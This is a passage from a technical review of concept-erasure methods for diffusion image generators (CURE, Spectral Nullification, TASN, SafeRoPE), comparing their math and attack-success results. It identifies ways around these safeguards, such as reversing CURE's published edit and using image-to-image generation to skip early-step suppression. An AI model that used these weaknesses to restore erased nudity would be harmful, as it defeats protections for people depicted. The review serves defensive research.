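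The energy weighting might explain CURE's weak result for nudity. The retain list can't, because Moon and colleagues used none for that concept. The energy shares r add up to one, so a larger and more varied set of forget prompts gives each direction a smaller share and removes it less strongly. Moon and colleagues used 50 nudity prompts for their own method. If they gave CURE the same prompts and the energy were spread evenly over 50 directions, each would have r = 0.02, and even at α = 5 the weight would be only 0.09. The energy of real embeddings is spread less evenly, but the tendency is the same. An operator who adds prompts to make removal more thorough may therefore weaken it unless they also raise α.

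Directions taken from prompts also depend on the prompts' wording. Moon and colleagues took directions from six short prompts per concept, such as "a photo of Pikachu", and trained a simple classifier on them. It recognised only 12% of new prompts that described the same concept in other words. The figure rose to 64% when they used the same six prompts and number of vectors but took the directions from cross-attention outputs recorded during generation. Their method, CASE, which builds on those outputs, lowered detection of nudity to 1.6%, but its score for neighbouring concepts fell to 40.2%, well below CURE's 57.4%. CASE competes directly with CURE, so Moon and colleagues had little reason to search for CURE's best settings.

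### Erasing many artists at once

The same weighting probably explains why CURE removed styles less effectively when Moon and colleagues erased many at once. They used CLIP scores to measure how well images matched prompts naming the erased artists, so a lower score means better removal. CURE's score rose from 21.2 with one artist erased to 25.6 with ten, 26.3 with 50 and 26.4 with 100. Prompts naming retained artists scored about 25.7 throughout. With 100 artists erased, the erased styles matched their prompts slightly better than the retained ones did, so the edit had almost no effect.

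If ten artists contribute ten equally strong directions, each direction has r = 0.1, and at α = 2 the edit removes 18% of it. With 100 artists and 100 equally strong directions, r is 0.01 and the edit removes 2% of each.

Das Biswas and colleagues saw the opposite problem. Unrelated images began to shift after about 50 artists were removed, and they report interference beyond 100. Both results could be right if the researchers combined the artists differently. Decomposing all the prompts together dilutes the removal, whereas editing out artists one at a time accumulates damage. Anyone removing a long list should therefore recheck the first few artists at the end, along with some who were never on the list.

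With 100 artists erased, other methods did suppress the target styles but also degraded the retained ones. CASE scored 16.3 on erased artists and only 19.6 on retained ones, and MACE scored 13.8 and 15.4. No method tested removed 100 styles and left the others intact.

### Spectral Nullification: scoring the components of each head

CURE chooses its directions using only text embeddings, whereas Bae and colleagues examine what the model does with those embeddings. Their method, Spectral Nullification, splits every head's OV matrix into components σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, where uᵢ is the input direction and vᵢ is the output direction.

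To find the components that matter for a concept, they compare the averaged embeddings of prompt pairs such as "a mountain" (c_base) and "a mountain in Van Gogh style" (c_concept). The score of a component is

σᵢ · (⟨c_concept, uᵢ⟩ − ⟨c_base, uᵢ⟩)

where the angle brackets stand for the dot product. The score measures how much the head's output along vᵢ changes when the concept enters the prompt. Bae and colleagues rank all components from all heads by the size of this score, ignoring its sign, and select the top k%. Ranking across heads is important because no small group of heads contains a whole concept. Bandara and colleagues found that the five most active of the 128 heads in Stable Diffusion v1.4 account for only 23% of the contribution for unsafe content and 18% for styles.

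The selected components form a set S, and the method rescales them in each head:

W′ = W + (α − 1) · Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, summed over the components in S

This α works the other way round from CURE's: a smaller value means stronger removal, and 0 deletes the components.

A component with a small singular value can easily rank first. Take three components, with invented numbers:

| Component | Singular value | Overlap with base prompt | Overlap with concept prompt | Score |
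|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.4 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.9 |
| C | 3 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.6 |

Component A is by far the strongest in the matrix, but the concept barely changes it. B is weak but responds sharply to the concept, so it ranks first. If the method selects one of the three components and sets α to 0, it deletes B. The head's output along B falls to 0 for both prompts, from 1.05 for the concept prompt and 0.15 for the base prompt. Deleting A instead would remove the 0.4 that the concept adds, but also an output of 4.0 from the base prompt.

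Bae and colleagues also found that, in the real model's heads that respond strongly to Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso, the components with high scores occurred throughout the range of singular values, in a different pattern for each painter. Deleting only the largest singular values would therefore leave much of a style intact and damage a good deal else.

The scoring ranks component C second even though the concept weakens it, because the ranking ignores the sign of the change. If the concept is nudity, C might help to draw clothes, which the word "nude" suppresses. Deleting C would remove an output of 1.2 from the harmless prompt without removing anything the concept adds. Selecting only components that the concept strengthens would avoid this and would be simple to test.

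### What the selected components contain

Bae and colleagues checked their selection of components by generating images with Stable Diffusion v2.1, first with the selected components deleted and then with all the others set to zero.

Images generated with only the components for a painter's style showed the style's patterns without any recognisable scene. Those generated with only the components for neon light showed glowing outlines where neon signs might have been. The components for nudity, however, produced complete human figures on their own, with details of their surroundings.

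Deleting the top 15–20% of components removed the concepts, and the nudity prompts then produced clothed people or empty scenes. The empty scenes suggest a problem, because a user who asks for a person should still get one. If the nudity components can generate a whole figure, some of them must also help generate clothed people. Deleting more than 30% of the components could degrade images in general.

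Removing a concept can take up to a fifth of all the components, so Bae and colleagues' description of these subspaces as compact seems too strong. Many of those components probably have other uses.

To see what the nudity components mean in words, they also took the difference between the nude and the ordinary prompt, kept only the part that lies along a head's selected components, and compared it with all 49,408 tokens in CLIP's vocabulary. The closest tokens included "nude", "naked", "topless" and "nsfw", along with some from related topics. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the difference between the two prompts already points towards "nude" before any components are selected. Repeating the comparison with randomly chosen components would show how much the selection adds.

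A plot of head outputs has a similar problem. Outputs for ordinary and concept prompts formed separate clusters before Bae and colleagues deleted the top 10% of components, and overlapped afterwards. But the team had chosen those components for separating the two kinds of prompt, so overlap was to be expected once they were deleted. The generated images are better evidence that the components carry the concept.

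### Related styles share components

Bae and colleagues tested whether different concepts use the same components by measuring the Jaccard similarity between the concepts' top 10% selections. Jaccard similarity is the number of components in both selections divided by the number in at least one. Two random 10% selections would share about 1% of all components and together cover 19%, giving a similarity of about 0.05. Two selections that shared half their components would have a similarity of 0.33.

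Most pairs of concepts had fairly low similarity, but related styles such as Van Gogh's and Monet's overlapped more. Bae and colleagues conclude that the model builds a style from a specific combination of components, many of which it also uses for other styles. Deleting Van Gogh's components therefore removes some of Monet's. The comparison counts components but ignores how strongly each one contributes, so deleting even a few shared components could noticeably harm the other concept if those components are important.

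### Attack success and loss of quality

For the nudity benchmarks, Bae and colleagues deleted the top 20% of components in Stable Diffusion v1.4. The table gives attack success rate (ASR) as a percentage. SLD-Strong is the guidance setting one level below SLD-Max.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell K16 | K38 | K77 | I2P | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 97.9 | 94.7 | 87.4 | 25.0 | 68.1 | 69.8 | 50.7 |
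| UCE | 22.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 | 8.1 | 41.0 | 38.1 | 21.1 |
| RECE | 10.5 | 9.5 | 7.4 | 4.2 | 25.0 | 21.5 | 9.2 |
| SLD-Strong | 19.0 | 10.5 | 6.3 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 11.7 | 7.0 |
| SAFREE | 65.3 | 55.8 | 45.3 | 6.3 | 29.9 | 38.5 | 14.8 |
| Spectral Nullification | 41.1 | 35.8 | 30.5 | 4.2 | 17.6 | 18.5 | 8.5 |

Spectral Nullification beats SAFREE on every set. It does slightly better than RECE on the last three, but much worse on Ring-A-Bell, where 31–41% of the prompts still produce nudity. Those prompts may express nudity along directions that a simple pair such as "a woman" and "a nude woman" does not reveal. SLD-Strong has a lower ASR than Spectral Nullification on all seven sets. Bae and colleagues reasonably call their results comparable to those of existing methods. The main attraction of their method is that an operator can inspect which components it deletes.

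Bandara and colleagues found that deleting 8% of the components lowered ASR on P4D from 69.8% to 43.3% and the CLIP score on COCO captions from 31.54 to 31.16. Deleting 20% lowered them to 18.5% and 30.64. The first 8% therefore reduced ASR by about 7 points for every 0.1 lost on the CLIP score, and the next 12% reduced it by fewer than 5. One would expect this if lower-ranked components carry less of the concept and more of everything else. They also show harmless pictures, including one of a woman on a city street, in which the 20% deletion visibly changed colours, layout and fine detail. They recover most of the lost CLIP score by varying the deletion over the denoising steps.

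Styles were harder to remove than nudity. Across 36 concepts, an automatic classifier still found the concept in 38.5% of images for unsafe content, 45.2% for objects and 54.8% for styles. Bandara and colleagues give no rates for the unaltered model in this test, so the figures can't show how much the deletion achieved in each group. They do suggest that a style can also come from components other than those that look like pure style in isolation.

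### Why shared directions cause collateral damage

Both methods remove a direction for every prompt that uses it. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, point out that the direction of a target concept also contains features it shares with neighbouring concepts. Cartoon characters share bold outlines and flat colours, painters share kinds of brushwork, and celebrities share the general structure of a face. Removing the full direction for Snoopy therefore also removes some of the cartoon style, which makes images of Mickey Mouse worse.

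The model's weights add to the problem for Spectral Nullification, because its input directions come from the OV matrix and are the same for every concept. In the toy matrix from the section on singular directions, they were (1, 1) and (1, −1). A concept along (1, 0) lies halfway between them, so deleting it completely would mean deleting both components, and with them everything the head does. CURE takes its directions from the concept, so it could remove (1, 0) by itself. Spectral Nullification does have the advantage that it can leave unchanged any head that doesn't respond to the concept.

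Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, propose a different remedy from CURE's retain list. They first subtract from each unwanted direction the part it shares with the retained concepts, then remove only the remainder. In the two-dimensional example, subtracting the component of (0.6, 0.8) along the harmless direction (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.8), so the edit removes everything along the second axis.

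Upman and colleagues make a softer correction. They replace the target direction t with

d = (BᵀB / M + γI)⁻¹ t

where the rows of B hold M retained concepts. The inverse shrinks the parts of t that the retained concepts use heavily. A large γ makes d almost the same as t, and a small γ gives more protection. With (1, 0) as the only retained concept and γ = 0.5, the target (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.4, 1.6), which points further away from the harmless word.

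The example shows how the remedies differ:

| Edit | Harmless word (1, 0) becomes | Concept (0.6, 0.8) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | (0.64, −0.48) | (0, 0) |
| CURE with a retain list | (1, 0) | (0.22, 0.29) |
| Saha and colleagues | (1, 0) | (0.60, 0) |
| Upman and colleagues, γ = 0.5 | (0.94, −0.24) | (0.38, −0.09) |

Every edit that protects the harmless word leaves some of the concept behind. CURE leaves the shortest remainder, but it still points exactly in the concept's direction. The method of Saha and colleagues leaves a longer remainder that points in the harmless word's direction instead. The second outcome seems safer, because classifier-free guidance could amplify a weak trace of the concept, while even a strong trace of something harmless does no harm. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, a 2026 conference paper, offers some support for this view. Its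 experiments suggest that a concept's meaning depends more on the direction of a neuron's weights than on their size.

Upman and colleagues tested their correction against AdaVD, a method that removes the plain target direction from the value vectors during generation. When they erased Snoopy, the correction preserved other characters better, lowering the FID from 5.7 to 4.4 for Mickey Mouse images and from 8.6 to 7.4 for SpongeBob. It also improved removal, since images generated from Snoopy prompts matched those prompts slightly less well. When they erased Van Gogh, the correction lowered the FID for Caravaggio from 6.8 to 4.8 and made almost no difference for Monet.

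The correction worked less well when Upman and colleagues erased Snoopy and Mickey together. Mickey's CLIP score, which should be low, rose from 19.9 with AdaVD to 22.6 with the correction, compared with 26.6 for the unaltered model. Several related targets are harder to separate from nearby concepts, as CURE's long lists of artists were. AdaVD is not a singular-direction method, but the correction would suit CURE, since both work with directions derived from the prompt.

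### What each method needs and changes

| | CURE | Spectral Nullification |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Prompts for the concept, and optionally for concepts to keep | Pairs of prompts with and without the concept |
| Matrix decomposed | Prompt embeddings | OV matrix of each head |
| Directions removed | The same in every layer | Different in each head |
| Weights affected | Keys and values | Values and outputs |
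| Settings | α (higher removes more) | Share of components k, and α (lower removes more) |
| Protection for related concepts | Retain list | None |

Neither method has to generate an image to choose its directions, so trying out a new concept is quick. By editing the keys, CURE changes how much attention each position in the image gives to each word. If an edit weakens the key for "nude", other words in the prompt receive more attention. Within a layer, Spectral Nullification doesn't change how much attention each word receives, only what the words contribute. Attention in later layers and steps can still shift, because the image features have changed.

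With Spectral Nullification, an operator can choose a different concept for each image. If the operator saves the altered matrices instead, those matrices alone are not enough to reconstruct components deleted with α = 0.

CURE's edit looks permanent but can be undone. At any finite α, and with more than one direction in the forget set, every weight f is below 1, so the edit shrinks directions without deleting them. In the earlier example with α = 5, the strongest direction keeps 7.9% of its length, and multiplying by 12.7 restores it. Someone who knows the edit can therefore compute its inverse and recover the original weights, apart from rounding errors. Das Biswas and colleagues recommend that developers publish the exact projection operator so that others can audit the edit. For Stable Diffusion, this reveals nothing new, because anyone can download the original model. But if a developer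 releases only the edited version of a model, anyone could use the published operator to reverse the removal. Even without the operator, someone who made a good guess at the forget prompts and α might come close.

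## Adjusting suppression over the denoising steps

Spectral Nullification deletes the same components at every denoising step, although a prompt has most of its effect on an image in the early steps. Bandara and colleagues measured when a concept's components are active. Their method, Timestep-Adaptive Spectral Nullification (TASN), uses these measurements to vary which components it weakens over time and how strongly. SAFREE's step rule and DuMo's learned weights also treat some steps differently, but neither is based on a measurement of the concept's activity.

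### Measuring a concept at each step

The measurement uses pairs of prompts such as "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a nude woman". For both prompts, Bandara and colleagues record what cross-attention adds to the image features at each step. They average each output over all positions in the image, subtract one average from the other, and take the dot product of the difference with the output direction v of each component. The size of this dot product, averaged over six prompt pairs, is δᵢ(t), the activity of component i at step t. The energy of the concept combines the activities of all components:

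E(t) = √(δ₁(t)² + δ₂(t)² + …)

Three components with activities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 would give an energy of 0.7.

Activity depends on the attention weights, which change as the image forms, so the operator has to run the model for every prompt pair to measure it. The scores in Spectral Nullification, by contrast, are fixed.

Because the energy measure averages over positions, it could miss small anatomical details that the prompt adds near the end of denoising. *SPARE* (2026), which describes a training method for concept removal, reports that cross-attention maps grow sparser as denoising proceeds, so each word acts on smaller areas. A strong change in a few positions nearly disappears in an average over the whole image, and opposite changes in different places cancel out.

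### Content fades first and styles last

Bandara and colleagues measured 36 concepts, twelve each of content, objects and styles. The content concepts are mostly unsafe material such as nudity, gore, weapons and drug use. The objects include churches, dogs and guitars, and the styles include Van Gogh and pixel art. The table shows the steps, out of 30, by which 50% and 90% of the energy has appeared, and the energy-weighted average step.

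| Category | SD v1.4: half | 90% | Average | SDXL: half | 90% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 4.2 | 13.6 | 7.4 | 5.2 | 14.9 | 8.0 |
| Object | 6.3 | 18.1 | 9.6 | 7.2 | 19.6 | 10.1 |
| Style | 8.7 | 22.4 | 12.4 | 9.9 | 23.2 | 12.9 |

If the energy were spread evenly over the steps, it would reach the halfway point at step 15, so even styles are most active early on. The difference between content and styles is large compared with the standard errors of about one step. It is less certain that objects fall between them. Bandara and colleagues conclude from the SDXL results that the order depends on the type of concept and not on the architecture, but both models are U-Nets from the same family.

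Nudity doesn't fit the content average well. In a later test on nudity, 43% of the energy falls in steps 0 to 5, 23% in steps 5 to 10, 22% in steps 10 to 20 and 12% in steps 20 to 30. The cumulative total passes 50% only after step 5 and 90% only after step 20, which is closer to the figures for objects. An operator should measure each concept separately instead of using its category's profile.

Bandara and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that the decline simply reflects cross-attention growing weaker for every word. They compared words such as "nude" with unrelated ones such as "algorithm", scoring each word at each step by its overlap with the components' input directions, weighted by the components' activities. They then subtracted the average score of the unrelated words. The remaining score for "nude" started high and fell towards zero. But the overlaps are the same at every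 step and only the activities change, so the score was bound to fall as the activities did. The test shows that the active components respond more to "nude" than to "algorithm", but it can't explain the decline.

Experiments that intervene during generation give better evidence that some concepts settle early. In *SPARE*, changing the prompt from "green apple" to "red apple" after the first few steps did not change the apple's colour. In *Uni-AdaVD*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed Snoopy from images generated by the transformer model FLUX when they intervened in steps 1 to 6 of 30, but not reliably when they started later. They judged this from example images of a single character.

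### From energy to a schedule

Let s(t) be the fraction of the selected components' output that the method removes at step t, so that s(t) = 1 − α(t) in the notation of Spectral Nullification. The signal passing through these components has a concept part of size c(t) and a remainder of size g(t), which Bandara and colleagues call interference. They look for the schedule that does the least damage to the remainder while removing at least an amount R of the concept:

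minimise Σ s(t)² g(t)², subject to Σ s(t) c(t) ≥ R

A small increase in s(t) adds to the damage at a rate of 2s(t)g(t)² and to the removal at a rate of c(t). In the best schedule, the ratio of these rates is the same number λ at every step. If one step offered more removal for the same damage, it would pay to move some suppression there. Hence

s(t) = λ c(t) / (2g(t)²)

If g(t) is also the same at every step, suppression should be proportional to the size of the concept part.

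Varying the fraction removed at each step can considerably reduce the damage. Suppose c is 1, 0.5 and 0.1 at three steps and g is 1 throughout. Removing fractions of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 gives a total removal of 1 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 1.26, with damage of 1.26. A constant schedule would have to remove 79% at every step to achieve the same total, and its damage would be 1.86.

The practical schedule uses the measured energy E in place of c and adds an exponent γ:

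α(t) = 1 − (1 − α_min) · (E(t) / E_max)^γ

Bandara and colleagues set α_min to 0, which deletes the selected components at the step with the highest energy. At relative energies of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, the method removes 100%, 50% and 10% of the components' output when γ = 1 (α = 0, 0.5 and 0.9), and 100%, 25% and 1% when γ = 2 (α = 0, 0.75 and 0.99). A larger γ therefore concentrates suppression around the energy peak.

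### A changing set of components

TASN starts from the same pool as Spectral Nullification, the 20% of components with the highest scores. At each denoising step, it weakens only those whose activity is at least a tenth of the strongest component's. If the activities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05, the threshold is 0.06, so the third component is not weakened.

The selected set of components shrinks quickly for content and objects as denoising proceeds. The set for styles starts out smallest but shrinks more slowly, so it is the largest by the middle of the process.

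Bandara and colleagues measure total intervention by multiplying the number of selected components by s(t) at each step and adding the results. Uniform nullification totals 49,140, from 1,638 components at each of 30 steps. For nudity, TASN totals 19,068, about 39% of that.

### Early suppression does most of the work

To test whether timing matters, Bandara and colleagues applied ordinary Spectral Nullification during only part of the denoising process. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) on P4D and the CLIP score on 1,000 COCO captions.

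| Intervention | ASR, P4D | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.76% | 31.54 |
| Uniform, steps 0–5 | 37.85% | 31.47 |
| Uniform, steps 5–10 | 57.64% | 31.41 |
| Uniform, steps 10–20 | 63.18% | 31.24 |
| Uniform, steps 20–30 | 67.43% | 31.12 |
| Uniform, all steps | 18.54% | 30.64 |
| TASN | 10.93% | 31.37 |

Suppression in steps 0 to 5 achieves 62% of the reduction that uniform nullification achieves over all steps, while lowering the CLIP score less than a tenth as much. Suppression in the last ten steps removes almost nothing but accounts for nearly half of the drop in CLIP score. This is the strongest evidence for TASN's basic idea. The two later windows are twice as long as the first and still remove much less, so length doesn't explain the difference.

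Surprisingly, deleting a fifth of the components in the later steps does more harm than removing the whole prompt from those steps, which Yi and colleagues found barely changed the images. One possible reason is that the model has learned to work with an empty prompt, whereas deleting components produces combinations of features that did not appear in training.

TASN has a lower ASR than uniform nullification on all seven prompt sets. Its rates include 30.2%, 10.1% and 21.0% on the three versions of Ring-A-Bell, 2.3% on I2P, 12.2% on MMA-Diffusion and 6.9% on UnlearnDiffAtk. Compared with SLD-Strong, the guidance-based method, TASN's ASR is lower by less than one percentage point on four sets, and higher by between 4 and 15 points on MMA-Diffusion and two versions of Ring-A-Bell. Its main advantage over SLD-Strong is a higher CLIP score.

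The same pattern holds across all 36 concepts. Bandara and colleagues tested each concept with 20 prompts and used a CLIP-based classifier to decide whether the concept still appeared.

| Category | ASR: uniform | SLD-Strong | TASN | CLIP score: uniform | SLD-Strong | TASN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 38.5% | 28.3% | 25.6% | 30.71 | 30.58 | 31.42 |
| Object | 45.2% | 33.4% | 36.7% | 30.84 | 30.63 | 31.35 |
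| Style | 54.8% | 44.1% | 41.2% | 30.96 | 30.74 | 31.28 |

TASN removes content and styles better than SLD-Strong, but objects less well. With 240 prompts per category, all three differences are small enough to be due to chance. TASN's lead of 8 to 14 points over uniform nullification is less likely to be due to chance. Styles remain the hardest to remove, and the classifier still detects them in two out of five images.

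### Is it the timing or the choice of components?

TASN intervenes less than uniform nullification, so Bandara and colleagues also compared it with a uniform version of about the same total size. This version is the 8% deletion from the previous section, which has a total size of 19,650. Its ASR of 43% and CLIP score of 31.16 are both much worse than TASN's. Bandara and colleagues take this as confirmation that TASN benefits from concentrating suppression at the right steps.

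However, the comparison changes more than the timing. The 8% version chooses its components from text embeddings, while TASN starts from a pool of 20% and selects those active during generation. A fixed set chosen by total activity over all steps would be a better control. Running TASN's schedule in reverse would be another simple test.

Each of TASN's two parts provides most of the gain on its own. The schedule alone, applied to the full pool, lowers ASR from 18.54% to 12.76% and raises the CLIP score from 30.64 to 31.25. The changing set alone, with full suppression at every step, gives an ASR of 11.71% and a CLIP score of 31.19. Adding the schedule to the changing set lowers ASR by only another 0.8 points.

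The changing set alone is also what the formula for α gives when γ = 0, because any positive energy raised to the power of zero is 1. It can therefore go in the same table as the other values of γ that Bandara and colleagues tested:

| γ | Output removed at energies 1, 0.5, 0.1 | ASR, P4D | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100%, 100%, 100% | 11.71% | 31.19 |
| 0.5 | 100%, 71%, 32% | 9.88% | 31.07 |
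| 1 | 100%, 50%, 10% | 10.93% | 31.37 |
| 2 | 100%, 25%, 1% | 11.14% | 31.42 |

Moving from γ = 0 to 0.5 lowers both ASR and CLIP score, whereas both would rise steadily down the table if softer suppression protected quality but removed the concept less effectively. The results probably vary randomly by at least a point or two in ASR and about 0.1 in CLIP score, which is as large as most of the differences between the four rows. The data do not show that γ = 1, the theorem's recommended value, is better than the others.

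The schedule's effect on removal is harder to explain. When it acts on the full pool, ASR is almost six points lower than with uniform nullification, even though the schedule never suppresses any component more. By the theory's measure it must remove less of the concept, and the test of separate time windows suggests that suppression at any stage lowers ASR. Perhaps uniform nullification also deletes components that help to draw clothes, since the ranking ignores whether a concept strengthens or weakens a component. Relaxing the suppression would then restore some clothing.

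The two figures may also come from different test conditions. The rates for uniform nullification match those of Bae and colleagues to the second decimal place on every prompt set, which suggests that Bandara and colleagues copied them. Every P4D rate in the earlier paper corresponds to a whole number of images out of 205. TASN's 10.93% does not, since 22 images would be 10.73% and 23 would be 11.22%. The newer tests may have averaged several runs or used different prompts. Running both methods with the same prompts and random seeds would show how much TASN improves removal.

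### Problems with the theory

The theorem assumes stable interference, meaning that g(t) hardly changes from step to step. Bandara and colleagues checked this by dividing the standard deviation over the steps by the mean, which gave 9.4% for g² and 67.1% for the concept's energy. The assumption therefore looks reasonable by this measure.

The CLIP scores suggest the opposite. Uniform nullification lowers the score by 0.07 over steps 0 to 5 and by 0.42 over steps 20 to 30, or 0.014 and 0.042 per step. If the damage per step triples, then either g² isn't constant or it doesn't measure damage to the image. Because the general formula divides by g², suppression would then need to fall faster than the concept's energy, which would favour a γ above 1.

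The meaning of g also changes during the argument. At first, g is general visual information that passes through the pool. But in stating the theorem, Bandara and colleagues write E² = c² + g², which makes g the part of the concept's own signal that lies in weakly active components. Removing that part would not be damage. The equation also makes E a poor substitute for c when the energy is low. If g and E are both 0.1, c is 0. Under the theorem, there would then be no suppression, but the practical schedule with γ = 1 still removes 10%.

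Even that equation requires the components' output directions to be at right angles to one another. Singular value decomposition guarantees this within one head, but heads in the same layer add to the same image features, and their directions can overlap. If TASN selects a component with output direction (1, 0) in one head but leaves out a component with direction (0.6, 0.8) in another, an output of 1 from the second component still adds 0.6 along the direction TASN is meant to suppress. Overlap also inflates the energy. A signal of (1, 0) has length 1, but its overlaps with the two directions are 1 and 0.6, which gives an energy of √1.36 ≈ 1.17.

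Bandara and colleagues write that the changing set entirely removes the interference from the targeted components. If so, the damage in the minimisation is zero however strong the suppression is, and the best schedule deletes the selected components completely at every step. The theorem can therefore justify softer suppression of the full pool, but not TASN's combination of the schedule with the changing set.

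The combination may still be useful in practice. Active components probably also carry harmless content, since the nudity components could generate whole human figures on their own. Weakening them less at quiet steps could then protect ordinary images, as the rise in CLIP score from 31.19 to 31.37 suggests. The theorem doesn't cover shared components, so it doesn't support this argument. A simple alternative to the schedule would be to suppress the changing set fully for the first ten steps and then stop.

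### Training on selected steps

Some training methods also concentrate on particular steps. Zhang, Lin and colleagues developed Key Step Concept Unlearning (KSCU), which trains the model away from the concept with a loss much like ESD's, but only on later steps. For nudity and classes of object, training covers steps 15 to 50 of a 50-step process. For styles it starts at step 25, and for individual people or landmarks it covers only the last 20% of steps. KSCU also varies the wording of the training prompts to make removal more robust.

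Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested several starting points for nudity:

| Training starts at step | Nudity detections removed | ASR, P4D | ASR, UnlearnDiffAtk | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.0% | 26.7% | 54.5% | 18.8 |
| 10 | 96.1% | 23.0% | 48.1% | 14.3 |
| 15 | 96.5% | 23.2% | 47.2% | 14.1 |
| 20 | 79.7% | 59.2% | 85.3% | 15.7 |

They conclude that the first 30% of steps have little influence on nudity, whereas TASN found that the first few steps mattered most. These results don't necessarily conflict, because TASN's window test restricts when the intervention acts, while the table shows which steps the training needs to include. The same weights operate at every step, so training on steps 15 to 50 also changes what the model does in steps 0 to 15.

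*Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), which describes a removal method for the fast generator SDXL-Turbo, supports this explanation. It reports that fine-tuning on a few early steps was enough to remove a concept, even when the model then generated images in 30 steps. If training on either early or late steps can work, the choice of training steps is weak evidence of when a concept forms.

*SDErasure*, by Miao, Fang and colleagues, uses a diffusion classifier to find the steps that matter most for each concept. The classifier recognises a concept from how well the model predicts noise when given different prompts. Training then moves the model's predictions at those steps towards those for a substitute concept, while additional losses protect the early steps and other concepts. Miao and colleagues report that FID fell from 9.51 to 6.74. In tests by Bandara and colleagues, SDErasure had an ASR of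 17.7% on P4D, but between 66% and 77% on Ring-A-Bell.

KSCU's results also show why TASN needs a better test of image quality. Including the early steps in training raised KSCU's FID from 14.1 to 18.8, while early suppression appeared to do almost no harm in TASN's window test. The methods differ, but they were also measured differently, since Bandara and colleagues report only CLIP scores for TASN, apart from a few example images. If early suppression moved a boat to the other side of the picture or changed the whole composition, the image would still match its caption and the CLIP score would hardly change. Using LPIPS and FID to compare TASN's images with the unaltered model's, on harmless prompts and with the same seeds, would reveal such changes.

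### Using a schedule outside the test conditions

The energy profile is specific to the sampler and number of steps, here DDIM with 30 steps. An operator who changes either should remeasure the profile, or at least match it by noise level instead of step number.

Since TASN's altered OV matrices differ from step to step, the operator can't save them as one edited model, as uniform nullification allows.

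Image-to-image generation could be a more serious gap. It starts from an existing picture with some noise added, so it skips the early steps, where TASN suppresses nudity most strongly. A user could supply a picture of a clothed person and ask for a nude version, and generation would start after the suppression had weakened. The published tests cover only generation from pure noise. Until someone tests this case, full suppression at every remaining step would be a safer setting for image editing, although it would reduce image quality more.

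## Applying the methods to transformer and video generators

Researchers developed most of the methods described so far on the U-Net of Stable Diffusion v1.4, but newer image and video generators mostly use transformers. Methods that change only the prompt's embeddings need little adaptation, but those that filter skip connections or edit cross-attention weights need a redesign.

### What a transformer changes

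Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX have no skip connections, so DuMo's eraser and FreeU's filter cannot be applied to them. SAFREE's published Fourier equation requires only a feature map, which the grid of image tokens can provide. Anyone applying it would still have to choose a transformer block by experiment, because FreeU's findings about the U-Net don't show which block to use.

Editing singular directions is harder in models with joint attention. In a U-Net's cross-attention, the value matrix receives only text embeddings, so its singular directions can be matched to words. *SafeRoPE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of block in FLUX, one with separate query, key and value matrices for text and image tokens, and one where both kinds of token share the same matrices. Deleting a direction from a shared matrix would also change the information that image tokens pass to one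 another, even when the prompt is harmless.

The separate text matrices are also difficult to edit, although they look like a better target. Text tokens attend to image tokens, so after the first block they carry information about the picture and change at every denoising step. As a result, they no longer match the fixed embeddings that Spectral Nullification uses to score its components. An operator would have to record the tokens during generation, and do so for more than 1,000 heads instead of 128.

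### Rotating unsafe directions in FLUX

SafeRoPE adapts the idea of concept directions to joint attention, building on the rotary positional embedding (RoPE) in FLUX. RoPE rotates each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position, so their dot product depends on how far apart the two tokens are. FLUX gives all text tokens position zero. When Yang and colleagues randomized these positions, most harmless prompts still worked, but nudity, violence and some artistic styles often failed to appear.

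They then replaced the random changes with learned rotations. For each head, they collect the queries and keys that unsafe phrases produce, apply singular value decomposition, and keep the strongest few directions as the columns of a matrix U. The risk score of a query q is the share of its squared length that lies in this subspace:

ρ = ‖Uᵀq‖² / ‖q‖²

The method acts only on heads that separate unsafe from safe prompts well. In these heads, the share of vectors scoring above 0.7 must be at least 50 percentage points higher for unsafe prompts. It multiplies each query by

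R = U exp(ρA) Uᵀ + (I − UUᵀ)

and treats keys in the same way. The trained matrix A sets the rotation inside the unsafe subspace, and the second term leaves everything outside it unchanged. Suppose the subspace consists of the first two coordinates and A stands for a quarter turn. The query (3, 0, 4) has a risk score of 9/25 = 0.36, so it turns by 0.36 × 90 = 32.4 degrees and becomes (2.53, 1.61, 4). Its length is still 5. A projection would have given (0, 0, 4).

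Applying the same rotation to a query and a key would leave their dot product unchanged, so the rotations must differ to have any effect. *SafeRoPE*'s training pushes the model's predictions for unsafe prompts away from the original predictions and keeps those for ordinary captions close to the originals. The conference listing describes the method as training-free, but the final paper describes this training.

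SafeRoPE uses a spectral method to find directions but not to suppress them. Like CURE, it decomposes the vectors that prompts produce rather than the model's weights. But it suppresses the directions by rotation, which preserves length and so weakens nothing. RoPE has its own frequencies, but SafeRoPE doesn't select among them.

The table shows the percentage of images from FLUX.1-dev in which the concept still appeared. Unsafe-1K is a set of prompts that Yang and colleagues built from unsafe phrases, modifiers and scene templates.

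| Concept | Unaltered | Random rotations | SafeRoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, Unsafe-1K | 38.8 | 35.2 | 15.4 |
| Nudity, I2P | 10.3 | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| Blood | 68.1 | 26.0 | 15.5 |
| Van Gogh | 76.7 | 24.6 | 19.2 |
| Pikachu | 62.4 | 26.4 | 13.3 |

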